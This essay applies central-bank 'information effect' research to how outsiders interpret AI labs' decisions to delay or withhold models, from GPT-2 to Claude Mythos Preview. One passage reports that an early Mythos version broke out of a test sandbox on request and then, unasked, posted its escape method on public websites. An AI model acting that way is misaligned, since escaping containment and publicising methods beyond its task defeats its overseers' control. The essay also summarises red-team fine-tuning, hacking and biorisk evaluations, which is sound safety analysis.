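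Two forecasters can be equally accurate and still know different things, so equal accuracy doesn't quite settle the question. Bauer and Swanson reply that the Fed's staff read the private forecasts and see nearly all the same data. If the staff knew anything more, their forecasts should be more accurate than the private ones, and they aren't. But Hoesch and colleagues point out that combining two imperfect forecasts can improve on both. A sensible forecaster might therefore learn something from the Fed even if the Fed has no overall advantage.

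In *Do Federal Reserve Policy Surprises Reveal Superior Information about the Economy?*, Faust, Swanson and Wright (2004) tested whether the Fed's decisions reveal what it knows, using nine official statistics, including employment, retail sales, consumer prices and growth. Like Friedrichs and Miller, they looked at rate decisions made too late to affect the figures but before they were published. If the Fed knew more than private forecasters and its surprises revealed that knowledge, the surprises should have helped to predict the figures, and forecasters should have revised their predictions in response. They found little sign of either, with the possible exception of industrial production, which the Fed itself compiles. The surprises didn't help to predict the Greenbook's longer-term forecasts either.

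Friedrichs and Miller reached the opposite conclusion about inflation forecasts, but from too few Fed meetings to overturn the earlier study.

Fed officials have worried about what people would infer from their decisions. Faust and colleagues cite the minutes of the June 2003 meeting, where one argument against a half-point cut was that it "might be misread" as a sign that officials were more concerned about the economy than they were. The committee made a smaller cut than investors expected, and June 2003 became one of the eight influential dates. Worry about an information effect thus helped produce a surprise that economists later counted as evidence of that effect. An AI lab could similarly choose a milder precaution than its test results justify because it expects outsiders to read too much into a pause.

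Bauer and Swanson also compared how share prices responded to the ten most influential announcements in Nakamura and Steinsson's sample and to the other 110. If the ten had carried good news about the economy, shares should have fallen less than usual after an unexpected tightening. Instead, an unexpected tightening of one percentage point lowered share prices by about 8% in the ten and about 7% in the rest.

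In nine of the ten, shares and interest rates moved in opposite directions. The exception was 20 March 2001, which Jarociński and Karadi use as their example of a Fed announcement that revealed bad news. But Bauer and Swanson say many investors had hoped for a cut of three-quarters of a point, so the half-point cut was itself a disappointment. Shares fell, and investors bet that the Fed would have to cut further in the following months. Both accounts fit the price movements, which suggests that outsiders should be careful when interpreting a single decision, even when they can follow the market minute by minute.

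### Disagreement about what the news means

In Bauer and Swanson's model, everyone agrees about the state of the economy, and investors misjudge only the Fed's rule. Sastry (2022), in *Disagreement About Monetary Policy*, adds the possibility that the Fed and investors see the same public news but differ in how much they trust it.

Sastry tells these explanations apart by looking at forecasts of interest rates and employment together. Suppose consumer confidence falls sharply. Investors who understand how bad the news is, but underestimate how much the Fed will cut rates, will predict interest rates that are too high. They will also predict employment that is too low, because they expect borrowing to cost more than it will. Investors who underreact to the news will also predict interest rates that are too high, but they will predict employment that is too high, because they think the economy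 is healthier than it is.

In US data since 1995, private forecasters overestimated both interest rates and employment after bad news. The Fed's forecasts were more pessimistic than theirs after such news, and the gap was between 30% and 70% of the private forecasters' predictable error. Sastry concludes that private forecasters' misjudgment of the Fed's policy rule cannot by itself explain the evidence, and that they must also have put less weight on public news than the Fed did.

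Private information about the economy hardly matters in Sastry's estimates. Removing it from the model made investors' beliefs after an announcement only 0.5% less sensitive to the real state of the economy. Differences in how much weight the central bank and investors gave to public news had an effect 40 to 50 times as large. These figures depend on a simplified model with one investor and one kind of economic shock, but the gap is so large that the differences in weight probably do matter more than private information.

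Outsiders should respond to this kind of surprise differently than if they had misjudged the lab's rule. If a lab reacts strongly to a public incident that its rivals had dismissed, outsiders may need to reassess the incident as well as the lab. The lab may have no private evidence and may simply have taken the public evidence more seriously than they did, perhaps rightly.

### How much of the information effect survives

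Bauer and Swanson don't claim to have ruled out the information effect. The slope of −0.588 combines everything that forecasters infer from a rate surprise, so a larger negative effect from higher borrowing costs could mask a small positive effect from good news about the economy. A few of the forecasters they surveyed also gave answers that allow for it. Their tests cover only the announcements that follow Fed meetings, and they cite work by Cieslak and Schrimpf that found a larger role for information in the meeting minutes and the Fed chair's speeches.

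Miranda-Agrippino and Williams (2026) offer a more direct challenge in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, *Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn’t Speak*. They agree that old news predicts the surprises in Fed announcements, but they doubt that investors' ignorance of the Fed's rule is the main reason. They measured how expected interest rates changed in the half-hour around the release of the jobs report and consumer price figures. Investors can learn about the economy from these releases, but not about how the Fed will behave. If investors' misjudging the Fed's rule were the whole explanation, older news should not predict how they react to the releases.

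Old news predicted investors' reactions in Miranda-Agrippino and Williams's data, which run from 1997 to early 2025 and leave out 2020 and 2021. When an employment figure had beaten expectations by one standard deviation, the interest rate that investors expected a year ahead rose by about two basis points around the next Fed statement and by about the same amount around the next jobs report. A different indicator predicted the reaction to consumer price releases. When they ran the same test at two in the afternoon on the same days, with no data coming out, they found no consistent pattern. The effects are weak, however, with old news explaining less than 4% of the variation around either kind of release.

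Miranda-Agrippino and Williams conclude that learning about the Fed's rule is at most part of the explanation, and that investors also revise their view of the economy when the Fed speaks. Their test supports the first conclusion more clearly than the second. A predictable reaction to a jobs report suggests that investors are slow to absorb public news, which is closer to Sastry's explanation than to the idea that the Fed has information they lack. The test also doesn't overturn Bauer and Swanson's result that forecasts move in the textbook direction once news is taken into account. Miranda-Agrippino and Williams say that the two explanations are hard to tell apart in the data, because both predict the same puzzling movements and economists remove those movements with similar corrections.

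Some other researchers still find an information effect. Acosta (2021), in *The Perceived Causes of Monetary Policy Surprises*, used the text of newspaper articles instead of the monthly survey to measure how growth forecasts changed. According to Miranda-Agrippino and Williams, a later version of that work found that the effects of the information in Fed announcements persisted after controlling for the response to news.

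The Fed may also have private information about its own long-run goals. In Ai and Hu's *A Model of Fed Information Effect* (2025), investors don't know these goals and try to infer them from the Fed's decisions. A surprise can then change what investors expect from the economy for years ahead, so that interest rates, growth forecasts and share prices all rise together. This looks just like an information effect, even though the Fed in the model has no special knowledge of the economy. Ai and Hu expect it to happen mostly when people are very unsure about future policy, and they find some support for this in market data. An unexpected pause at an AI lab could similarly reveal a change in what its leaders want, even if there was no new test result.

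### When the bank publishes its forecasts too

Outsiders would have less to infer if the decision-maker published its private view along with its decision. The Fed has done something close to this since 2013, releasing its Summary of Economic Projections at the same time as its rate decision at every other meeting. *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand* (Martinez and Sinclair, 2025) found that the surprises were typically two to three times as large at these meetings as at the others.

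The timing makes it likely that the projections were responsible. Before the Fed began publishing them in 2007, surprises were no larger in the months that would later have projections than in other months. From 2008 to 2012, the Fed published the projections an hour or more after its decision, outside the half-hour in which economists measure the surprise. Surprises in months with projections were again no different in size from those in other months.

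Since December 2017, Bloomberg has asked market participants what they expect the Fed to project. Martinez and Sinclair subtracted these expectations from the published projections to measure the surprise in each one. They compared these surprises with Bauer and Swanson's measure of policy surprises, which excludes the part that public news can predict. Surprises in the projections for growth, unemployment and inflation explained up to 30% of the variation in policy surprises at those meetings, and almost all the difference between meetings with and without projections. The estimate uses only 23 meetings, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

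Forecasters also responded, contrary to what most of them told Bauer and Swanson. When the Fed's projection for core inflation, which excludes food and energy, differed from what a forecaster had expected the Fed to project, the forecaster later moved their own inflation forecast by about a tenth of the difference. Martinez and Sinclair suggest that the July 2019 survey got a different answer because it took place in a quiet period, before the pandemic and the inflation that followed. But the responses are modest. Martinez and Sinclair note that Goldman Sachs explicitly changed its economic outlook after only two of 28 Fed meetings with projections between 2018 and 2025, although it changed its view of future Fed policy at least eight times.

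This is good evidence that investors care what the Fed thinks, but not that they can work it out from a rate decision. If anything, the smaller surprises at meetings without projections suggest that the decision alone reveals little.

The Bank of England's old publication schedule makes it easier to separate the effect of a rate decision from that of a forecast. Until 2015 the Bank published its inflation forecasts a few days after its rate decisions, so economists could measure the market's response to each. Martinez and Sinclair report that Hubert (2025) used this gap to find that publishing the forecasts dampened the information effect. Investors were less likely to misread a rate change because they no longer had to guess how much of it reflected the Bank's view of the economy and how much reflected its policy. Central Banking's *Better information bolsters policy pass-through* summarises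 an earlier paper in which Hubert found that more information about the economy can make policy more powerful, but only when the information and the policy work in the same direction.

The American and British results are compatible. Publishing a forecast can cause a larger reaction on the day, because people learn something new, and still give them a more accurate idea of why the bank acted. But the bank needs a forecast it is willing to stand behind. In 2026 the Bank of England chose not to publish its usual central forecast. Taylor called this decision unusual in *Central reservations*, a speech published by the Bank. The only other recent case was in May 2020, when the pandemic had just begun and the Bank offered a single "illustrative scenario" instead. An AI lab with inconclusive test results faces a similar choice. It can publish them with its decision and explain how uncertain they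 are, or announce the decision alone and let outsiders guess.

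## Four earlier decisions and what later came out

AI developers have no rule like the Fed's, which publishes its staff forecasts after five years. But enough has come out about four decisions between 2019 and 2025 to check what outsiders inferred from them. In three of the four, the developer acted before it had finished testing for the danger that worried it, so the decision could not have revealed the results. The exception was Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model in 2022, when the company was mainly worried about how its rivals would react.

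### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text, but did not release the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The company released a version about 8% of the size and withheld the training data and training code. The decision was a surprise because AI researchers usually shared their models.

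Outsiders drew opposite conclusions from the decision. Much of the press took it to mean that GPT-2 was dangerously good at writing fake news. Many academics thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. The Next Web quoted another researcher, Matt Gardner, complaining that OpenAI had given early access to journalists but not to any researchers he knew of.

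Outsiders had few private results to guess at, because OpenAI had already published GPT-2's scores, which beat the previous records on seven of eight language benchmarks. It had also said that the model wrote reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics. OpenAI knew much less about misuse, such as whether readers would believe the model's fake news. It said it wasn't sure its decision was right and called it an experiment in how to publish AI research.

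OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 surprised outsiders mostly because of the rule OpenAI used for releasing models. They had expected a lab to release a model like this one, and they learned that OpenAI would withhold a model because of a danger it could imagine but had not measured. OpenAI also gave up little by withholding GPT-2, because it had no product that depended on the model, so a lab that wanted attention could have made the same decision as a lab that was afraid.

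Withholding the model also offered little protection. Howard estimated that another group could train a similar one in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. That would stop a hobbyist but not a government trying to influence an election. OpenAI acknowledged that others could reproduce its work and said it hoped to give people time to discuss the implications.

From May 2019, OpenAI released larger versions in stages and gave selected partners access to the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions.

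| Parameters | Public release | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | not reported |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion (full model) | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The full model was only slightly more convincing than the version already public, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and other ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it noted that it could not know about every threat.

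People who inferred that GPT-2 was dangerous were right that its text was convincing and that bad actors could adapt it, but the harm they feared had not visibly happened. The lack of visible harm is weak evidence that the full model would have been harmless in February, since most people couldn't use it until November. It is still some evidence, because at least one outsider, a recent Brown University graduate named Vanya Cohen, had built an open copy by August, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

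The charge of hype is harder to settle. OpenAI got a lot of publicity, but it also watched for misuse for nine months. It kept to its staged release even after other groups had published larger models, when holding GPT-2 back could no longer protect anyone much. OpenAI said it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release, which fits its original description of the decision as an experiment. This suggests that the academics, though right to doubt the danger, were too quick to assume that OpenAI was after publicity.

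### Anthropic's delay of Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the same month, described the decision publicly. Outsiders who first heard about the delay then were interpreting it after it had ended.

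The decision was probably expensive. NDTV quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" because of it.

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, treated the delay as a costly signal. CSET thought Anthropic's commitment to safety was more credible because the company had given up possible revenue by waiting until another company released a similar product. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Many people in the AI safety community read the delay the same way, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile in TIME.

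CSET drew a conclusion about Anthropic's values, not about Claude's test results. The same decision can be strong evidence about a lab's values and no evidence about its test results. Suppose a safety-minded lab would delay a powerful model 60% of the time, and a purely commercial lab would do so 10% of the time, whatever their tests showed. Someone who sees a delay should multiply the odds that the lab is safety-minded by six. But the delay was equally likely after alarming or reassuring results, so it shouldn't change their opinion of the model's tests.

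The 2022 delay seems to have been close to this. Amodei's stated reason was that releasing Claude might start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He could have had that worry without any alarming test results, as long as Claude was much better than anything the public had seen. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the public state of the art was smaller, which supports this reading. Outsiders could therefore infer that Claude had been unusually capable for its time, but they had little reason to infer that it had done something dangerous in testing, and Anthropic didn't say in its account that it had.

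The inference about values has held up in part. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public, so it was wrong to conclude from the delay that the company would always stay behind the frontier. The evidence fits a narrower conclusion much better, that Anthropic would hold a model back to avoid starting a race but would compete once one was under way. Amodei gave roughly that account himself, and it resembles the company's 2026 policy, which makes its commitment to delay depend on what rivals are doing.

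Most of what is known about the reasons for the delay comes from Anthropic and its chief executive, and the story is good for the company's reputation. But the company presumably did lose revenue, whatever its motive. Amodei wasn't certain the decision had been right, telling Perrigo it was "not totally clear-cut", since a race began anyway.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which required stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. These included separate AI systems that scan conversations and block help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical,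 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic did not say that Opus 4 could do this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company was still evaluating whether the protections were necessary. But Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule the danger out. Its policy required the stronger protections in that situation too, because it allowed the weaker ones only for models that Anthropic had determined were sufficiently far below the threshold.

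This decision was precautionary. In Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said, "We’re not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". But the article opened with the possibility that the newest models could help terrorists create bioweapons, and a hurried reader might have remembered only that. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter on the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had.

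A made-up example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a model's results are alarming, a 40% chance that they are inconclusive and a 50% chance that they are reassuring. A company that waits for its results would take the precaution every time if they were alarming, 80% of the time if they were inconclusive and 10% of the time if they were reassuring. Once the company takes the precaution, Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities in the third column.

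| Private results | Before the decision | After, if the company waited for its results | After, if it had planned the precaution in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 10% | 21% | 12% |
| Inconclusive | 40% | 68% | 47% |
| Reassuring | 50% | 11% | 41% |

The chance that the results were reassuring falls from 50% to 11%. The chance that they were alarming doubles, but they are still more than three times as likely to have been inconclusive as alarming.

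The last column is for a company that decided on the precaution before it had the results. It would certainly go ahead after alarming or inconclusive results, and I assume a 70% chance that it would also go ahead after reassuring ones, since it had already done the work. Outsiders can therefore infer very little about the results from the precaution.

Opus 4 had features of both. After releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to use stronger protections for its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, so that it would be ready early and could start improving them. The use of ASL-3 protections was therefore weak evidence about Opus 4, and outsiders learned more from Anthropic's statement that the model had performed clearly better. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time without the new protections.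 Under the company's policy, that meant it had ruled out the danger for Sonnet 4, a firmer conclusion than any it had reached about Opus 4.

Anthropic published more results that September in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans of participants who had used Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4. Those plans also contained substantially fewer critical failures.

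Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, and Anthropic had much less evidence about laboratory work. A 2024 trial with an earlier Claude had found no benefit, but it had only eight participants and used basic procedures. Four months after the release, Anthropic still described its decision as precautionary.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger laboratory trial. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily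 be chance.

The AI group got further through most of the individual steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning.

This trial gives little support to the inference that Opus 4 could turn a novice into a bioweapons maker. It doesn't show that the model was safe either, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The more modest inference, that Anthropic's tests had not been reassuring, was correct. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models were passing the readily available biology tests, but those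 results were not enough to make a strong public case that the risk was high.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI twice delayed releasing an open-weight model in the summer of 2025. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computers and retrain it, even to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

The two delays had different reasons. On 10 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the model would miss its planned June release because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, Altman announced another delay to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Only the July delay was a safety decision, so an outsider would have been wrong to count both as signs of danger.

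Some observers doubted the July explanation as well. They suspected that OpenAI wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison with Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the same day. Others wondered whether OpenAI had found a serious problem at the last minute.

OpenAI released the model on 5 August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, along with a study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers had tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag exercises.

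Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already placed below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available to the public but didn't substantially advance them. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The published results don't support the view that OpenAI had found a dangerous level of capability. They describe the model it released, so they can't rule out a problem that it found in July and fixed before August. They also don't show whether Kimi K2 influenced the timing. But Altman had said that the company needed to run more tests, and a delay for more testing is mainly evidence that the company doesn't yet have the results it wants. Such a delay would be likely whether those results later turned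 out well or badly.

The reassurance in August was also partly relative, because OpenAI compared its model with those people could already download. The same model would seem to add less danger if a rival had already released a strong one. If the tests had gone badly, OpenAI might also have published much less about them.

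## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it did not plan to release to the public. The company had finished its main tests before deciding, and it published many of the results the same day. Outsiders therefore had less to infer than with GPT-2 or Claude Opus 4. They mostly had to decide whether to believe Anthropic, and its willingness to give up sales was part of the evidence.

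Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because the model was extremely good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tools had already tested five million times. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking.

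Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

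The model's existence was already public by then. In late March, security researchers had found nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had mistakenly left publicly accessible, including a draft blog post about the model. Digital Watch reports that Anthropic brought its announcement forward because of the leak, so outsiders can infer little from the date.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview solved all 35 capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic took from the public Cybench set, on each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

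The bigger change was in writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later version of that test, Mythos Preview reliably wrote working exploits and could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences. The system card also reports that outside testers found Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems. Nor could it find a new way out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computer for testing) that was properly configured and updated.

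Anthropic could not publish everything, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives technical details of patched flaws. For many others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the finding in April. A lab can use this method to commit to private results before it is safe to reveal them, but outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the lab chose a representative sample.

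According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy did not oblige Anthropic to withhold the model, so someone who knew the whole policy could still have expected a release. In terms of the decision equation, part of the surprise came from the company's decision rule. Digital Watch wrongly described the policy as structuring the decision, with the model at or near the ASL-3 threshold for cybersecurity.

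The system card also concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would be low even if Anthropic released the model to everyone. Anyone who took the decision to withhold the model as a sign that it was dangerous in general therefore inferred too much.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning that it most closely followed the company's intentions, but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment risk. This is because people give a more capable model harder tasks and supervise it less, so its rare failures can do more damage. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sandbox and message a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the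 overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security.

Such behaviour was probably not the main reason for the limited release, although Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* linked reports of it to that decision. Anthropic's staff had been using versions of the model since 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review that the company had never required before, and they often let it work with little supervision. Anthropic would probably not have allowed this if it had mainly feared what the model might do by itself.

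### Why giving up revenue can be persuasive

In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence used education to explain when a costly signal is informative. Employers can't directly see how able job applicants are. If able people find it easier to earn a degree, less able people may decide it isn't worth the effort. Employers can then treat a degree as a sign of ability, even if the graduate learned nothing useful. If a degree were equally hard for everyone, it would still take effort to earn, but employers couldn't use it to identify able applicants.

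For an AI developer, the difference comes from what it avoids by withholding a model. If the model is dangerous, a release could lead to attacks, lawsuits and a loss of trust. If the model is harmless, the developer avoids almost none of this and still loses the sales. It gains from withholding the model when:

harm avoided + side benefits > revenue given up

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a release would earn $300 million. Avoiding the harm is worth $1 billion to a company with a dangerous model and $20 million to a company with a harmless one. If withholding a model brings no side benefits, only the company with the dangerous model does it, so outsiders can infer that a withheld model is dangerous.

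Now suppose withholding a model also brings $300 million in publicity and goodwill. The company with the harmless model then gives up $300 million to gain $320 million, so it withholds too. It also withholds if there is no publicity but it has so few spare chips that a release would earn only $10 million. In both cases the two companies behave identically, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and outsiders learn nothing about the model from the decision.

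Anthropic's decision had some of these weaknesses. It brought a lot of publicity, and it favoured large companies that Anthropic would like as customers. The $100 million in credits was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their list price to supply and they gave potential customers a free trial. Only the $4 million in donations clearly cost Anthropic its full stated value.

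Bluffing about the model's abilities would have been risky. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, some of which compete with it and employ excellent security researchers, and the UK government also tested the model. If the model had been ordinary, they would soon have noticed, and the publicity would have become negative. A company with a capable model has much less to fear from such tests. The outside testing probably made Anthropic's claim more believable than the lost revenue did, since nobody outside Anthropic could measure that loss.

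### Danger, marketing or too few chips

Some observers accepted Anthropic's explanation at once. The software developer Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasted OpenAI's general precaution over GPT-2 with Anthropic's specific worry that anyone with a credit card could have used the model to attack nearly all important software. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most concerned about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

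Sam Altman of OpenAI called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported on 22 April that he had compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. The $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was free use, but Altman's wider point doesn't depend on that. He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI competed with Anthropic and had itself released a similar model to a limited number of customers that month.

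The marketing explanation has support beyond Altman's word. The Financial Times' *Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* noted that both companies were racing towards a share offering. Investors worried that AI models were becoming interchangeable, and a model too powerful to sell helped answer that worry. Software companies without access might also lose business to rivals who could tell customers that Mythos had checked their products. This shows that Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, but not that it did, since a company can also profit from a true warning.

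The security expert Bruce Schneier told the newspaper that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its coding agent and could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos. *Release tension* makes a similar argument from Mythos's price, which was five times that of Opus 4.6 and suggested that it used far more computing power. Anthropic had also recently limited how much customers could use Claude at busy times.

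The evidence for a shortage is good, but a shortage explains only part of what Anthropic did. A company that is short of chips can raise its price, cap each customer's use or sell to the highest bidder. It has no obvious reason to restrict the model to cybersecurity work, or to give away up to $100 million worth of scarce capacity. More likely, the shortage reduced what Anthropic gave up by withholding the model, since it may not have been able to sell much access anyway. If so, outsiders should have given that sacrifice less weight as evidence, though they could still use the published test results.

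The Financial Times concluded that outsiders could not tell how much of the decision came from self-interest and how much from caution. That conclusion was fair in April. Whether the model was dangerous is a separate question, and one that outsiders could test.

### What governments, banks and rivals reacted to

Anthropic had briefed senior US officials before it gave the model to outside organisations, according to Digital Watch. The officials included staff from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with companies on AI testing. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest Wall Street banks to warn them about the risks.

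The officials were probably acting on the private briefings, since they are unlikely to have had time to study the 244-page system card, which came out that day. A forecaster who treated the meeting as independent confirmation would have counted Anthropic's claims twice, unless the officials had checked them first. Still, the US government had no wish to promote Anthropic. In February it had ordered federal agencies to stop doing business with the company in a dispute over military use of its models. A day after the announcement, ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that the Trump administration had not yet commented on Project Glasswing.

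In Britain, officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority began urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre. They planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within two weeks. The UK could also check the claims itself, because Anthropic had given the UK's AI Security Institute early access. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that governments disagreed about the model but thought they needed independent verification. They treated Anthropic's decision to withhold it as a reason to investigate, which seems about right given that it was unclear how much the decision cost Anthropic.

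OpenAI's limited release came within about a week of Anthropic's, too soon for OpenAI to have developed a model in response. OpenAI may have copied the form of Anthropic's release, or both companies may have been reacting to the same progress in hacking ability. On 17 April, Fortune reported that Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, was calling for urgent international cooperation over Mythos Preview's abilities.

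Schneier also said that someone could have given the same warning six months earlier or later. Anthropic had already claimed to have used Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, to find 500 serious flaws. Some of the alarm in April was therefore a late response to public information, similar to the forecasters' slow reactions in Sastry's work. Officials and banks could have seen the trend in published results, but Anthropic's refusal to sell its best model got their attention in a way that benchmark scores had not.

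### What outside tests found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was the first detailed check by a body that had tested earlier models in the same way. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

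The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had gained access, but it could not say whether the model could also attack well-defended ones.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well on several hacking tests and caused no obvious disaster. Sceptics took this as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated. But some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had given its partners a stronger one. On 13 May, the AI Security Institute published results for a newer version in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (date from Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

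| Model | The Last Ones, completed attempts | Cooling Tower, completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

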